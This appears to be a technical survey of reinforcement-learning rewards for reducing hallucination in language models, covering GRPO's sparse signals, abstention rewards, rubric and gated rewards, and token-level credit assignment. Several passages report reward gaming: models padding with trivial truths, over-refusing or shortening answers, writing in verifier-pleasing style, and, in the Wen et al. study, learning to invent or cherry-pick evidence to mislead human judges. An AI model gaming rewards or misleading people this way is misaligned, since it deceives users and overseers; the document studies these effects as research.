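So far each group has contained both clean and flawed answers, but this becomes less likely as responses get longer. Suppose the reward is 1 only if a response has no false claims, and each claim is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A response with $n$ claims is then clean with probability $0.9^n$, and all eight rollouts contain an error with probability $(1 - 0.9^n)^8$.

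| Claims in the response | Clean responses | Groups of eight with no clean response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 30 | 4% | 71% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 99% |

If all eight rewards are 0, no rollout did better than the others, so every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the prompt then contributes nothing to the gradient, and the same happens if all eight rewards are 1. With 30 claims per response, 71% of the groups would yield no update, even though the average response has 27 true claims.

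The assumption of independence makes these figures too pessimistic. Snowballing tends to cluster errors in some responses, which leaves more of the others clean.

In the *BALTO* pilot, 94.7% of groups of eight contained at least one hallucinated response. Many of these groups would still produce an update, since GRPO needs only one clean response to compare with the flawed ones. But groups in which at least five of the eight responses were hallucinated accounted for 76.6% of all the hallucinations. In such a group, a yes-or-no reward treats a response with one wrong figure the same as a response full of wrong figures.

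Clay and colleagues tested how rare a success can be before training fails. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation and gave nothing for partial matches. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models also differ in size, but further experiments separated this from the effect of starting rate. Training a model beforehand to produce the quotation made the task easy, and training it to avoid the quotation made the task impossible.

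They also tried a graded reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. This is still one number for the whole response, but it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. Clay and colleagues conclude that, with an accurate enough reward of this kind, a model can learn behaviour it almost never showed at the start. The problem in the table therefore comes from the all-or-nothing score, and partial credit would make it much less severe.

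### How noisy a binary reward is

Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that binary rewards are one reason why reasoning models hallucinate. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In six comparisons, the reasoning models hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts on three benchmarks. In four of the six, however, the reasoning model had learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, so it is hard to attribute the difference directly to the reward. Li and Ng support their explanation with three theorems, which also motivate FSPO, a training method that checks individual sentences.

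The first concerns noise. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct response, and suppose that every correct response has the same gradient vector $u$. The REINFORCE estimate $g$ is then $u$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = p\,u, \qquad \text{Var}(g) = p(1-p)\,\|u\|^2, \qquad \frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

In Li and Ng's formula, the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and so goes to zero along with $p$, although they state in their theorem that it is extremely high when $p$ is small. The relative noise, meaning the variance divided by the squared mean, does grow as $p$ shrinks, as they note at the end of their proof. Going from $p = 0.5$ to the 4% of the 30-claim answer cuts the variance to about a sixth but raises the relative noise from 1 to about 23. Averaging over independent rollouts divides the relative noise by their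 number, so the 30-claim answer needs about 23 times as many rollouts for the same relative accuracy. The formula also uses a single vector $u$ that ignores differences in wording between correct responses, so it leaves out the additional noise from irrelevant tokens.

In their second theorem, Li and Ng claim that maximising a binary reward forces the policy to keep its entropy high, where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. They argue that this spread increases the risk of hallucination. The proof assumes that every unexplored response keeps some minimum probability, which almost immediately implies a minimum entropy. The reward itself does not require this, since a policy that always gives the same correct answer has zero entropy and the highest possible reward. The theorem is better read as practical advice, because a model cannot learn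 from a correct answer that it never samples.

The third theorem correctly shows that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer receives no gradient, because its reward is always zero. Li and Ng call this a "spurious local optimum", but the name doesn't fit. They acknowledge in their proof that any small increase in the probability of a correct answer would improve the expected reward, so the policy is at a flat minimum. A language model also gives every token some probability, so in practice the gradient is tiny instead of exactly zero, but the effect on training is much the same if none of the sampled responses is correct.

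### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO partly compensates for rare successes by dividing by the standard deviation. In a large group, where a share $p$ of the responses is correct, the advantages approach

$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

As $p$ nears 0, a rare correct response has a very large advantage and each of the many flawed ones has almost none. As $p$ nears 1, a rare error receives a very large penalty. A theorem in *BALTO* states that this penalty grows without limit. This is true of the formula, but in a group of eight, neither the advantage nor the penalty can exceed $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ in size, which is reached when one response is correct and seven are flawed, or the reverse. The same limit applies to rewards of any kind, and the experiments in *BALTO* also used eight rollouts per prompt.

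Division by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. As *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows, the expected GRPO gradient for a prompt with a binary reward approaches

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big)$$

as the group grows. GRPO therefore still raises the probability of success, but an equal gain in $p$ counts for more on prompts where $p$ is close to 0 or 1. The weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares this with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division and gives every prompt the same weight.

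The extra weight does not make a rare success more informative. Every advantage in a group is divided by the same number, so the signal and the noise grow by the same factor. The expected update still vanishes as $p$ falls, because $\nabla p = p\,u$, where $u$ is the vector from Li and Ng's calculation. When $p$ is small, the expected update is about $\sqrt{p}\,u$ for a very large group. It is smaller for a group of eight. Nearly every useful group of that size has exactly one clean response, which happens with probability of about $8p$, and the average update is about $2.65\,p\,u$. At $p = 0.01$ that is $0.026\,u$, compared with $0.1\,u$ for a very large group.

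### Whether feedback on each step is necessary in theory

These difficulties are specific to particular algorithms. Theoretical results are mixed on whether a total reward contains enough information for any algorithm to learn efficiently.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider learning from a fixed set of episodes. For each episode the learner knows all the states and actions but only the total reward. They fit a reward model that gives every step a number, choosing the numbers so that their sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. The learner can then use this model as if it had received feedback on each step. With $n$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the model's error in predicting the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

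$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did so. The result assumes that the true reward is a sum over steps and that one of the candidates matches it. Under these conditions, learning from totals needs more data than learning from step-by-step rewards by at most a power of the number of steps.

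This result is surprising because a reward model could match an episode's total reward while overrating the first half and underrating the second half by the same amount. The proof relies on different episodes passing through the same state. When many beginnings lead to one state and many endings follow it, these errors cannot cancel in every combination.

In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then essentially becomes a ratio of probabilities for complete texts. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the old one did, this ratio is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees very little with either kind of feedback. It also concerns a policy's expected reward and does not guarantee that the tokens responsible will be found.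 A model that assigned the whole penalty for the wrong birth year to the final full stop would match the totals perfectly.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own episodes. The paper's algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about $C_{\text{cov}} H^3 / \varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the function classes. Its candidate value and reward functions must include close approximations of the true ones. It also requires completeness, meaning that the learner's functions can represent the result of a one-step update to any candidate value function. When the current state and action fully determine the next state, as in text generation, a simpler algorithm works without completeness.

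The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single data distribution could cover all the policies being considered. For text, it can grow as fast as the number of possible responses unless the policies are restricted, for example to those close to the starting model.

Chen and colleagues also prove that feedback on each step is sometimes essential. They construct two-step problems in which the learner already knows how actions lead to states and the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. With a reward for each step, an existing algorithm needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$. The total is uninformative because the learner sees a simple reward only as part of a much harder one, in which almost every choice looks equally good until the learner is already close to the best. The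 difficulty can't come from length, since the problems have only two steps.

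## Designing a better score for the whole text

The Turing answer contains five true claims and one false one, and there are many ways to combine them into a single score. The method determines whether a model raises its score most by correcting the year, leaving it out, refusing to answer or adding harmless facts around it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose the user asks only for the year of Turing's birth. A common scoring rule gives 1 for the right year and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing scores $p$ on average, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a major reason hallucination persists is that developers tune models to do well on tests that use this rule. They propose including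 a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and guessing raises the expected score only if $p$ is above 0.75.

The same calculation works for any reward with separate values for correct answers ($c$), abstentions ($a$) and wrong answers ($w$). Answering has the higher expected reward when

$$p > \frac{a - w}{c - w}.$$

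Researchers have chosen very different rewards for abstaining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small reward of 0.1 for abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives abstentions the same reward as correct answers.

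| Reward | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Answering pays if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (never) |

If the model assigns a 40% probability to its best guess for Turing's birth year, the first two rewards favour answering and the last two favour abstaining.

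Right-or-wrong rewards can also remove caution that a model already had. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement training cut models' refusal rates by more than 80%, and that the models then confidently answered unanswerable questions. Making unanswerable mathematics problems 10% of the training data restored much of the models' tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL's three-way reward led to 28.9% fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning across four tests of factual knowledge.

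Wang and colleagues' results broadly match the threshold of 0.1. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered only 2.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 70.6% wrongly. After training, it abstained on most of them, and wrong answers fell to 13.0%. On TriviaQA, the trained model still attempted about three quarters of the questions. Correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%.

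This caution depended on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed that instruction from all the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

### A binary reward based on retrieved evidence

Chen and colleagues call their reward Binary RAR, for retrieval-augmented reward, and apply it to short and long answers alike:

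$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between } y \text{ and the retrieved documents} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The Turing answer gets 0 if the documents give his birth year as 1912. If they do not mention the year, it gets 1, because the verifier penalises only contradictions, not unsupported claims.

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. Before training, Chen and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each prompt and discarded prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picked eight passages from those pages for each response, and Qwen3-32B compared the whole response with them in one pass. This was two to four times faster than using VeriScore as the reward because it didn't require extracting separate claims.

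Since abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, the reward alone gives a model no reason to answer. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty for that. For one prompt, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so both are multiplied by the same factor and stay in the same proportion to each other. Suppose the starting model gives the right year 20% of the time, abstains 10% of the time and is wrong otherwise. With a small $\beta$, the ideal policy would answer correctly two thirds of the time and abstain for the rest. Real training falls short because the model often cannot distinguish its correct guesses from its wrong ones on a new question.

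The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, including a comparison run that used VeriScore as a graded reward. AlpacaEval measures how often an automatic judge prefers the model's answers over a fixed competitor's on ordinary requests.

| Measure (%) | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, biographies | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| Incorrect claims, WildHallucinations | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
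| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It also lost some correct answers, but fewer than 15% of them. When the researchers told it to guess every time, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had not erased the facts.

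The KL penalty needed careful tuning. In one test with $\beta = 0.001$, the model learned to write very short, less useful answers, and raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value probably differs between models. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the reward was not the only thing that preserved those abilities.

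### Graded rewards for precision, detail and relevance

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) gives a flawed answer partial credit. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in a response and $F$ of them are supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1 + F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[y \text{ beats } y_{\text{ref}}].$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that a response without claims gets 0 instead of an undefined value. The second term rewards detail, and each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The third term is 1 if a language model judges the response to be better than one the untrained model wrote for the same prompt.

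For the Turing answer, $F = 5$ and $T = 6$. With $\lambda$ and $\mu$ both set to 0.1, and assuming the answer wins its comparison, the reward is $0.71 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.99$. Deleting the false claim raises it to 1.11. Keeping the false claim and adding six trivial true ones raises it to 1.19, provided the answer still wins the comparison. In that case, padding increases the reward more than removing the error does.

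That comparison is meant to catch irrelevant padding. Published results suggest the combination can work. Across six benchmarks of long answers, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while the answers became 23% more detailed and were no less helpful.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that separates these aims further, with a factual checklist prepared before training and separate terms for general quality, correct format and excessive length.

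### Refusals, short answers and trivial truths

A model can raise most of these scores without learning anything new, most simply by saying nothing that a verifier could reject. For long answers, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only if the evidence supported every claim, and they trained without the KL penalty. On FActScore's biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that passed this test rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. However, the trained model refused about 30% of the questions, and a response with no claims counted as correct, so perhaps a third of the passing responses were error-free biographies.

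Models also learn to write less. The average number of claims in those biographies fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Wang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by deducting up to 0.2 from answers with little detail, but the deduction was probably too small. An error-free answer with minimal detail still scored 0.8, while a detailed answer scored 1 if it was error-free and 0 if it was not. Adding detail therefore raised the expected score only if the longer answer had more than an 80% chance of being error-free. If each extra claim is true with probability 0.9, that chance is 81% with two extra claims, which is just high enough, but 73% with three, which is too low.

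Wang and colleagues tested two other remedies. One compared the number of claims in a response with the number in the untrained model's response. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of any version on all three tests of long answers. The other added a bonus when a judge found the response more informative than the untrained model's, and this hardly increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge marked down the untrained model's longer responses for their many errors.

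Graded scores instead encourage models to fill the text with safe statements. Chen and colleagues report that models trained on VeriScore added true but irrelevant information, or replaced specific details with general statements that were almost certain to be true. For example, "Turing was an influential figure in the history of computing" is hard to get wrong, but counts as much towards the score as a date. This explains how a model can make far fewer errors while its AlpacaEval win rate drops from 54.7% to 42.2%. Their comparison used VeriScore without the separate terms for detail and relevance, so it does not test the full three-part reward.

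### Paying for coverage with a rubric

Claim counts cannot tell a central fact from a trivial one. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues instead wrote a rubric for each question, listing the points that a good answer must include and some that are optional. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a rubric, and a third model merged them. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

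$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c / r_t & \text{if a required point is missing} \\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c / o_t & \text{if all the required points are present,} \end{cases}$$

or simply 0.8 if all the required points are present and the rubric has no optional ones. Their preferred reward is $0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$, where $G$ is 1 only if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted, and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

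Suppose the Turing rubric has four required points, the answer covers three of them, and the judge prefers it. Then $C$ is 0.6 and the reward is $0 + 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.34$. Correcting the year would add 0.5, and covering the missing point would add 0.08. But $G$ is still all-or-nothing, so once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower the reward. A model that is likely to make a mistake somewhere therefore raises its reward by covering more points, even inaccurately.

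Wang and colleagues trained two models with five rewards. "Supported" is the share of answers in which every sentence passed. The proxy reward combines $G$ with bonuses for detail and relevance, adapted from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: supported | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
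| Untrained | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.206 | 0.364 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.512 | 0.163 |
| Proxy | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.496 | 0.223 |
| Support and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.499 | 0.457 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.382 | 0.461 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.149 | 0.528 |

Both models became less accurate when rewarded only for coverage and left things out when rewarded only for support. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, the support-only reward shortened responses so quickly that the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. They prefer the three-part reward because it was the only one that led both models to beat their untrained versions on support, creative writing and a separate checklist test. If only accuracy and coverage matter, the simpler mix of support and rubric looks better for the DeepSeek model, since it nearly matches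 the support-only reward on accuracy with far more coverage.

The averages exaggerate how much coverage Qwen lost to the support-only reward. About 70% of the drop comes from biographies written from memory, where coverage fell from 0.39 to about 0.04. Coverage of these biographies fell almost as far under every other reward, including the rubric-only one, so the support term cannot be the main cause. On questions with a source document, the loss was smaller but clearer, from 0.60 to 0.43. The same process also produced the rubrics used for both the reward and the test, which favours rewards that include them.

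### Weighting claims and adding gates

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, deals with both padding and excessive caution. It starts with a task reward $R_{\text{task}}$, which measures how well the response meets a list of clinical criteria, and subtracts a penalty for the share of claims that are false or uncertain. That share is 1/6 for the Turing answer, but restating "Turing was a mathematician" in three other ways would lower it to 1/9.

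Baichuan's remedy is to group claims with similar meanings and count each group once. Each group's representative claim $c_k$ has a salience weight $w_k$, which is its highest cosine similarity to any sentence in the response. The factuality term is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[c_k \text{ is refuted or uncertain}]}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

(The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The three restatements now fall into one group, so the share stays at 1/6 if the weights are equal. According to the report, this neutralises padding, but the formula only deals with repetition. Adding six different true facts would still halve the penalty. The weight also doesn't measure how much a claim matters to the patient or the question. A claim extracted from a short sentence stating one trivial fact closely resembles that sentence, so it may well receive a higher weight than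 an important claim from a complicated sentence.

The second part is a gate, which applies the penalty only to responses that already do well on the task:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\, R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda(R_{\text{task}}) = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate is almost closed at a task reward of 0.75, half open at 0.85 and almost fully open at 0.95. It lets the model learn to give good medical answers before facing the full penalty for errors.

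The gate can give a better response a lower total reward. If one claim in six is false, a response with a task reward of 0.80 has a total of about 0.79, while one with a task reward of 0.90 has a total of only 0.75, because more of the penalty applies. Within that range, the model would gain by making a flawed answer slightly worse. This cannot happen when the weighted share of errors is below 8%. Baichuan's responses were below that threshold on average, but individual responses may not be.

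The factuality term nonetheless nearly halved the share of the model's claims that searches refuted, from 4.68% to 2.45%, while its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a smaller experiment, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations by about the same amount but sharply lowered the HealthBench score. That experiment changed the weighting and the gate together, so it does not separate their effects. Baichuan also measured hallucinations with a more careful version of the pipeline that supplied the reward, so this measurement could miss some of the same errors.

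Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, use a stricter gate to combine accuracy with creative writing. Their reward model marks the passages $\hat{S}$ that the source does not support. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{creat}} & \text{if it marks nothing} \\ -|\hat{S}|/|y| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{creat}}$ comes from comparing the response with a reference answer and $|\cdot|$ is length. If the wrong year makes up 1% of the Turing answer, the reward is −0.01 and good writing earns nothing. A clean version would earn at least 1 if the writing reward is not negative. The size of the error makes some difference, but the large jump is between clean and flawed.

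HARPO also changes the training data over time, from 95% creative prompts at the start to 5% at the end. Yu and colleagues compared it with training on either goal alone and with a plain average of the two rewards:

| Qwen3-4B (%) | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers | Creative writing | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Accuracy only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
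| Writing only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

HARPO did much better than the plain average on summaries and general requests, and slightly worse on the other two measures. It is unclear how much of this is due to the gate. When Yu and colleagues kept the gate but mixed the two kinds of prompt at a fixed rate, 4.09% of summaries contained hallucinations, slightly more than with the plain average. The order of the training data may therefore matter more than the gate.

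The hallucination rates in the table come from the same reward model used to train the policy. On a separate set of human-labelled summaries, this model detected only 61% of those with hallucinations. During training, a missed hallucination would receive the full reward, so the policy could learn to make the errors that the reward model fails to detect, and the reported rates would not include those errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same model for training and evaluation. They also ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

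### Binary or graded

The main argument for a graded score is that it still gives a signal when every rollout contains an error, whereas a binary score produces no update in that case. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they considered building a fixed training set from their reward, because for many prompts all the responses had the same score. Wang and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of responses that have identical scores with new groups but requires extra computation.

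How often a response has no errors depends on what counts as an error. When people checked claims for the VeriScore study, search results contradicted fewer than 3% of them and were inconclusive for 42%. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being contradicted, about 40% of responses with 30 claims will have no contradicted claims. If the chance of an error is 10%, about 4% will have no errors. Binary RAR can therefore be much less sparse than a reward that requires support for every claim, but it achieves this by ignoring false claims that the retrieved pages do not address.

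The argument for a binary score is that small differences in a graded score may be noise or padding. GRPO amplifies these differences because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose eight rollouts each contain 30 claims and are equally accurate, but the verifier approves 27 claims in four of them and 26 in the others. The scores are 0.90 and 0.87, and the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the rollouts had been perfect and half entirely false. A binary score gives all eight rollouts 0, so the verifier's mistakes don't teach the model to prefer some over others. But binary scores can also be noisy, because one wrongly rejected claim makes a response with no false claims fail.

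A model can still game a reward that has only two values. When Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response with a VeriScore above 0.5, the model's answers still got worse. They also got worse when the reward was a 0–10 accuracy rating from the team's own verifier, because the model learned to write in a style that the verifier rated highly. Chen and colleagues conclude that Binary RAR works because it judges the response as a whole and gives no partial credit.

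Comparisons by other researchers give it less of an advantage. Wang and colleagues tested the share of supported claims against their all-or-nothing score and found the graded version very slightly better on individual claims, with little difference for complete responses. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared a VeriScore reward with Binary RAR on five benchmarks, using VeriScore's combined measure of precision and informativeness:

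| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards' scores differ by less than one point for every model. The measure favours the VeriScore reward, but this does not explain why the two smaller Qwen models gained almost nothing from Binary RAR and got slightly worse with the VeriScore reward. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all its correct claims about people and dropped most of the false ones, which should raise the combined measure considerably. In Luo and colleagues' version, Qwen3-8B's score for biographies went from 39.90 to 40.05. Luo and colleagues' training seems to have changed the model very little, so the comparison is weak evidence against Binary RAR, but it shows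 that the original gains are not easy to reproduce. The choice of prompts, verifier and KL penalty may matter as much as the choice between a binary and a graded score.

### Text that misleads without a false claim

An answer that credits Turing with work on Enigma but omits the earlier Polish successes could receive the full reward under Binary RAR, because nothing in it contradicts the evidence. It would also have perfect precision under a graded score. HARPO's reward model flags unsupported passages, and Baichuan's penalty counts false or uncertain claims, so neither is designed to detect the omission. All of these scores can miss true statements that are misleading in combination, even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

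A rubric can help if its writer foresees the problem. If the rubric requires the Polish work to be mentioned, an answer that leaves it out gets a lower coverage score. But a rubric that lists only facts to include would not penalise an answer that mentions the Polish work in a misleading order or plays down its importance.

Rewarding the more helpful or relevant answer could even make the problem worse. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues instructed the judge making this comparison not to focus on factuality, since another part of the reward covered it. A confident, one-sided account that passes the claim check might then win because it reads better than a careful one.

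In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval on questions about long passages and on programming problems. After training, people judging the answers in limited time were more likely to approve them, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. On the passages, the model learned to invent evidence, to select only evidence that suited its answer and to argue more consistently for wrong conclusions. A claim checker with access to the passage could catch the invented evidence but would accept the selected evidence, because each quotation is genuine.

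## Estimating which tokens affected the final score

Training can leave the reward at the end of a response and still give each token its own advantage by estimating how much that token raised or lowered the final score. Researchers disagree about whether these estimates are accurate enough to be worth computing.

### The value of a partial text

The value of a partial text is the average score the policy would get if it finished the response many times from that point:

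$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x, y) \mid s_t\right].$$

When the only reward comes at the end, a token's advantage is the change in value it causes, $A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. For the last token, the actual score replaces $V(s_{t+1})$.

Suppose an answer about Turing scores 1 if it contains no false claims and 0 otherwise. The model writes the year as two tokens, "19" and then either "12" (75% of the time) or "11" (25%). With invented numbers, the values might be:

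| Text so far | Value | Change from the last token |
|---|---|---|
| "Turing was born in" | 0.60 | |
| "Turing was born in 19" | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Turing was born in 1912" | 0.78 | +0.18 |
| "Turing was born in 1911" | 0.06 | −0.54 |

The value after "1911" is slightly above 0 because the model might still withdraw the claim. Nearly all of the penalty falls on the token "11", and the true claims that follow receive almost none. The token "19" receives no penalty because both the right year and the wrong one begin with it.

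The value can also drop before the visible error. In the prime-number example, it would fall at GPT-4's opening "No", because few continuations from there reach the right answer, and the false multiplication would barely change it. However, the value only predicts the score, so it does not fall at an error that the scorer will miss.

### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO trains a network to predict these values, and its predictions can be wrong. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) controls how far the update relies on them. Leaving out the KL penalty, it first calculates the change at each step,

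$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $V$ set to 0 after the last token. It then adds up the changes from that step onwards, giving later ones less weight:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The decay $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the change at the token itself counts. If the network has learned the values in the table, "11" has an advantage of −0.54 and the words before it have an advantage of 0, but any error in the network's estimates directly affects the update. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the actual final score minus the value before the token. The harmless word "in" then has an advantage of −0.60 in this rollout. Such penalties average out over many rollouts, as they do for the plain policy gradient, but they add noise.

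A value of $\lambda$ between these extremes spreads each change back to earlier tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the drop at "11" lowers the advantage of the token ten places earlier by about 0.32.

This works badly if the network has learned nothing and predicts the same number $c$ everywhere. All the changes are then 0 except the last, which is $R - c$, and the advantage becomes

$$A_t = \lambda^{T-t}(R - c).$$

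With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 steps before the final reward receives $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of that reward. If "11" is token 21 of the 100-token answer, it receives 1.7% of the penalty, while the final full stop receives all of it.

### Why PPO failed on long mathematical reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

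They trace the shortening to the common practice of starting the value network as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The value network's predictions therefore rise as the text gets longer, even when the new tokens contribute nothing. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token, GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ adds a false bonus of about 0.20 to a token far from the end, but only about 0.08 to one with ten steps left. The comparison with the real reward at the end could correct this, but it has little effect on early tokens. Training then favours early tokens over late ones, which shortens the responses.

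Yuan and colleagues stopped response length from collapsing by training the value network before they updated the policy. They kept the policy fixed, sampled responses and fitted the network to the actual final rewards.

The second problem is that the final reward fades before it reaches early tokens. PPO implementations often use the same $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and the value network's training targets. If $\lambda$ is below 1, a value network that starts out uninformative learns very little about early tokens. Later updates can pass information backwards in stages, but this is slow over thousands of tokens. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose decoupled GAE, which uses $\lambda = 1$ for the value network's targets and keeps $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy.

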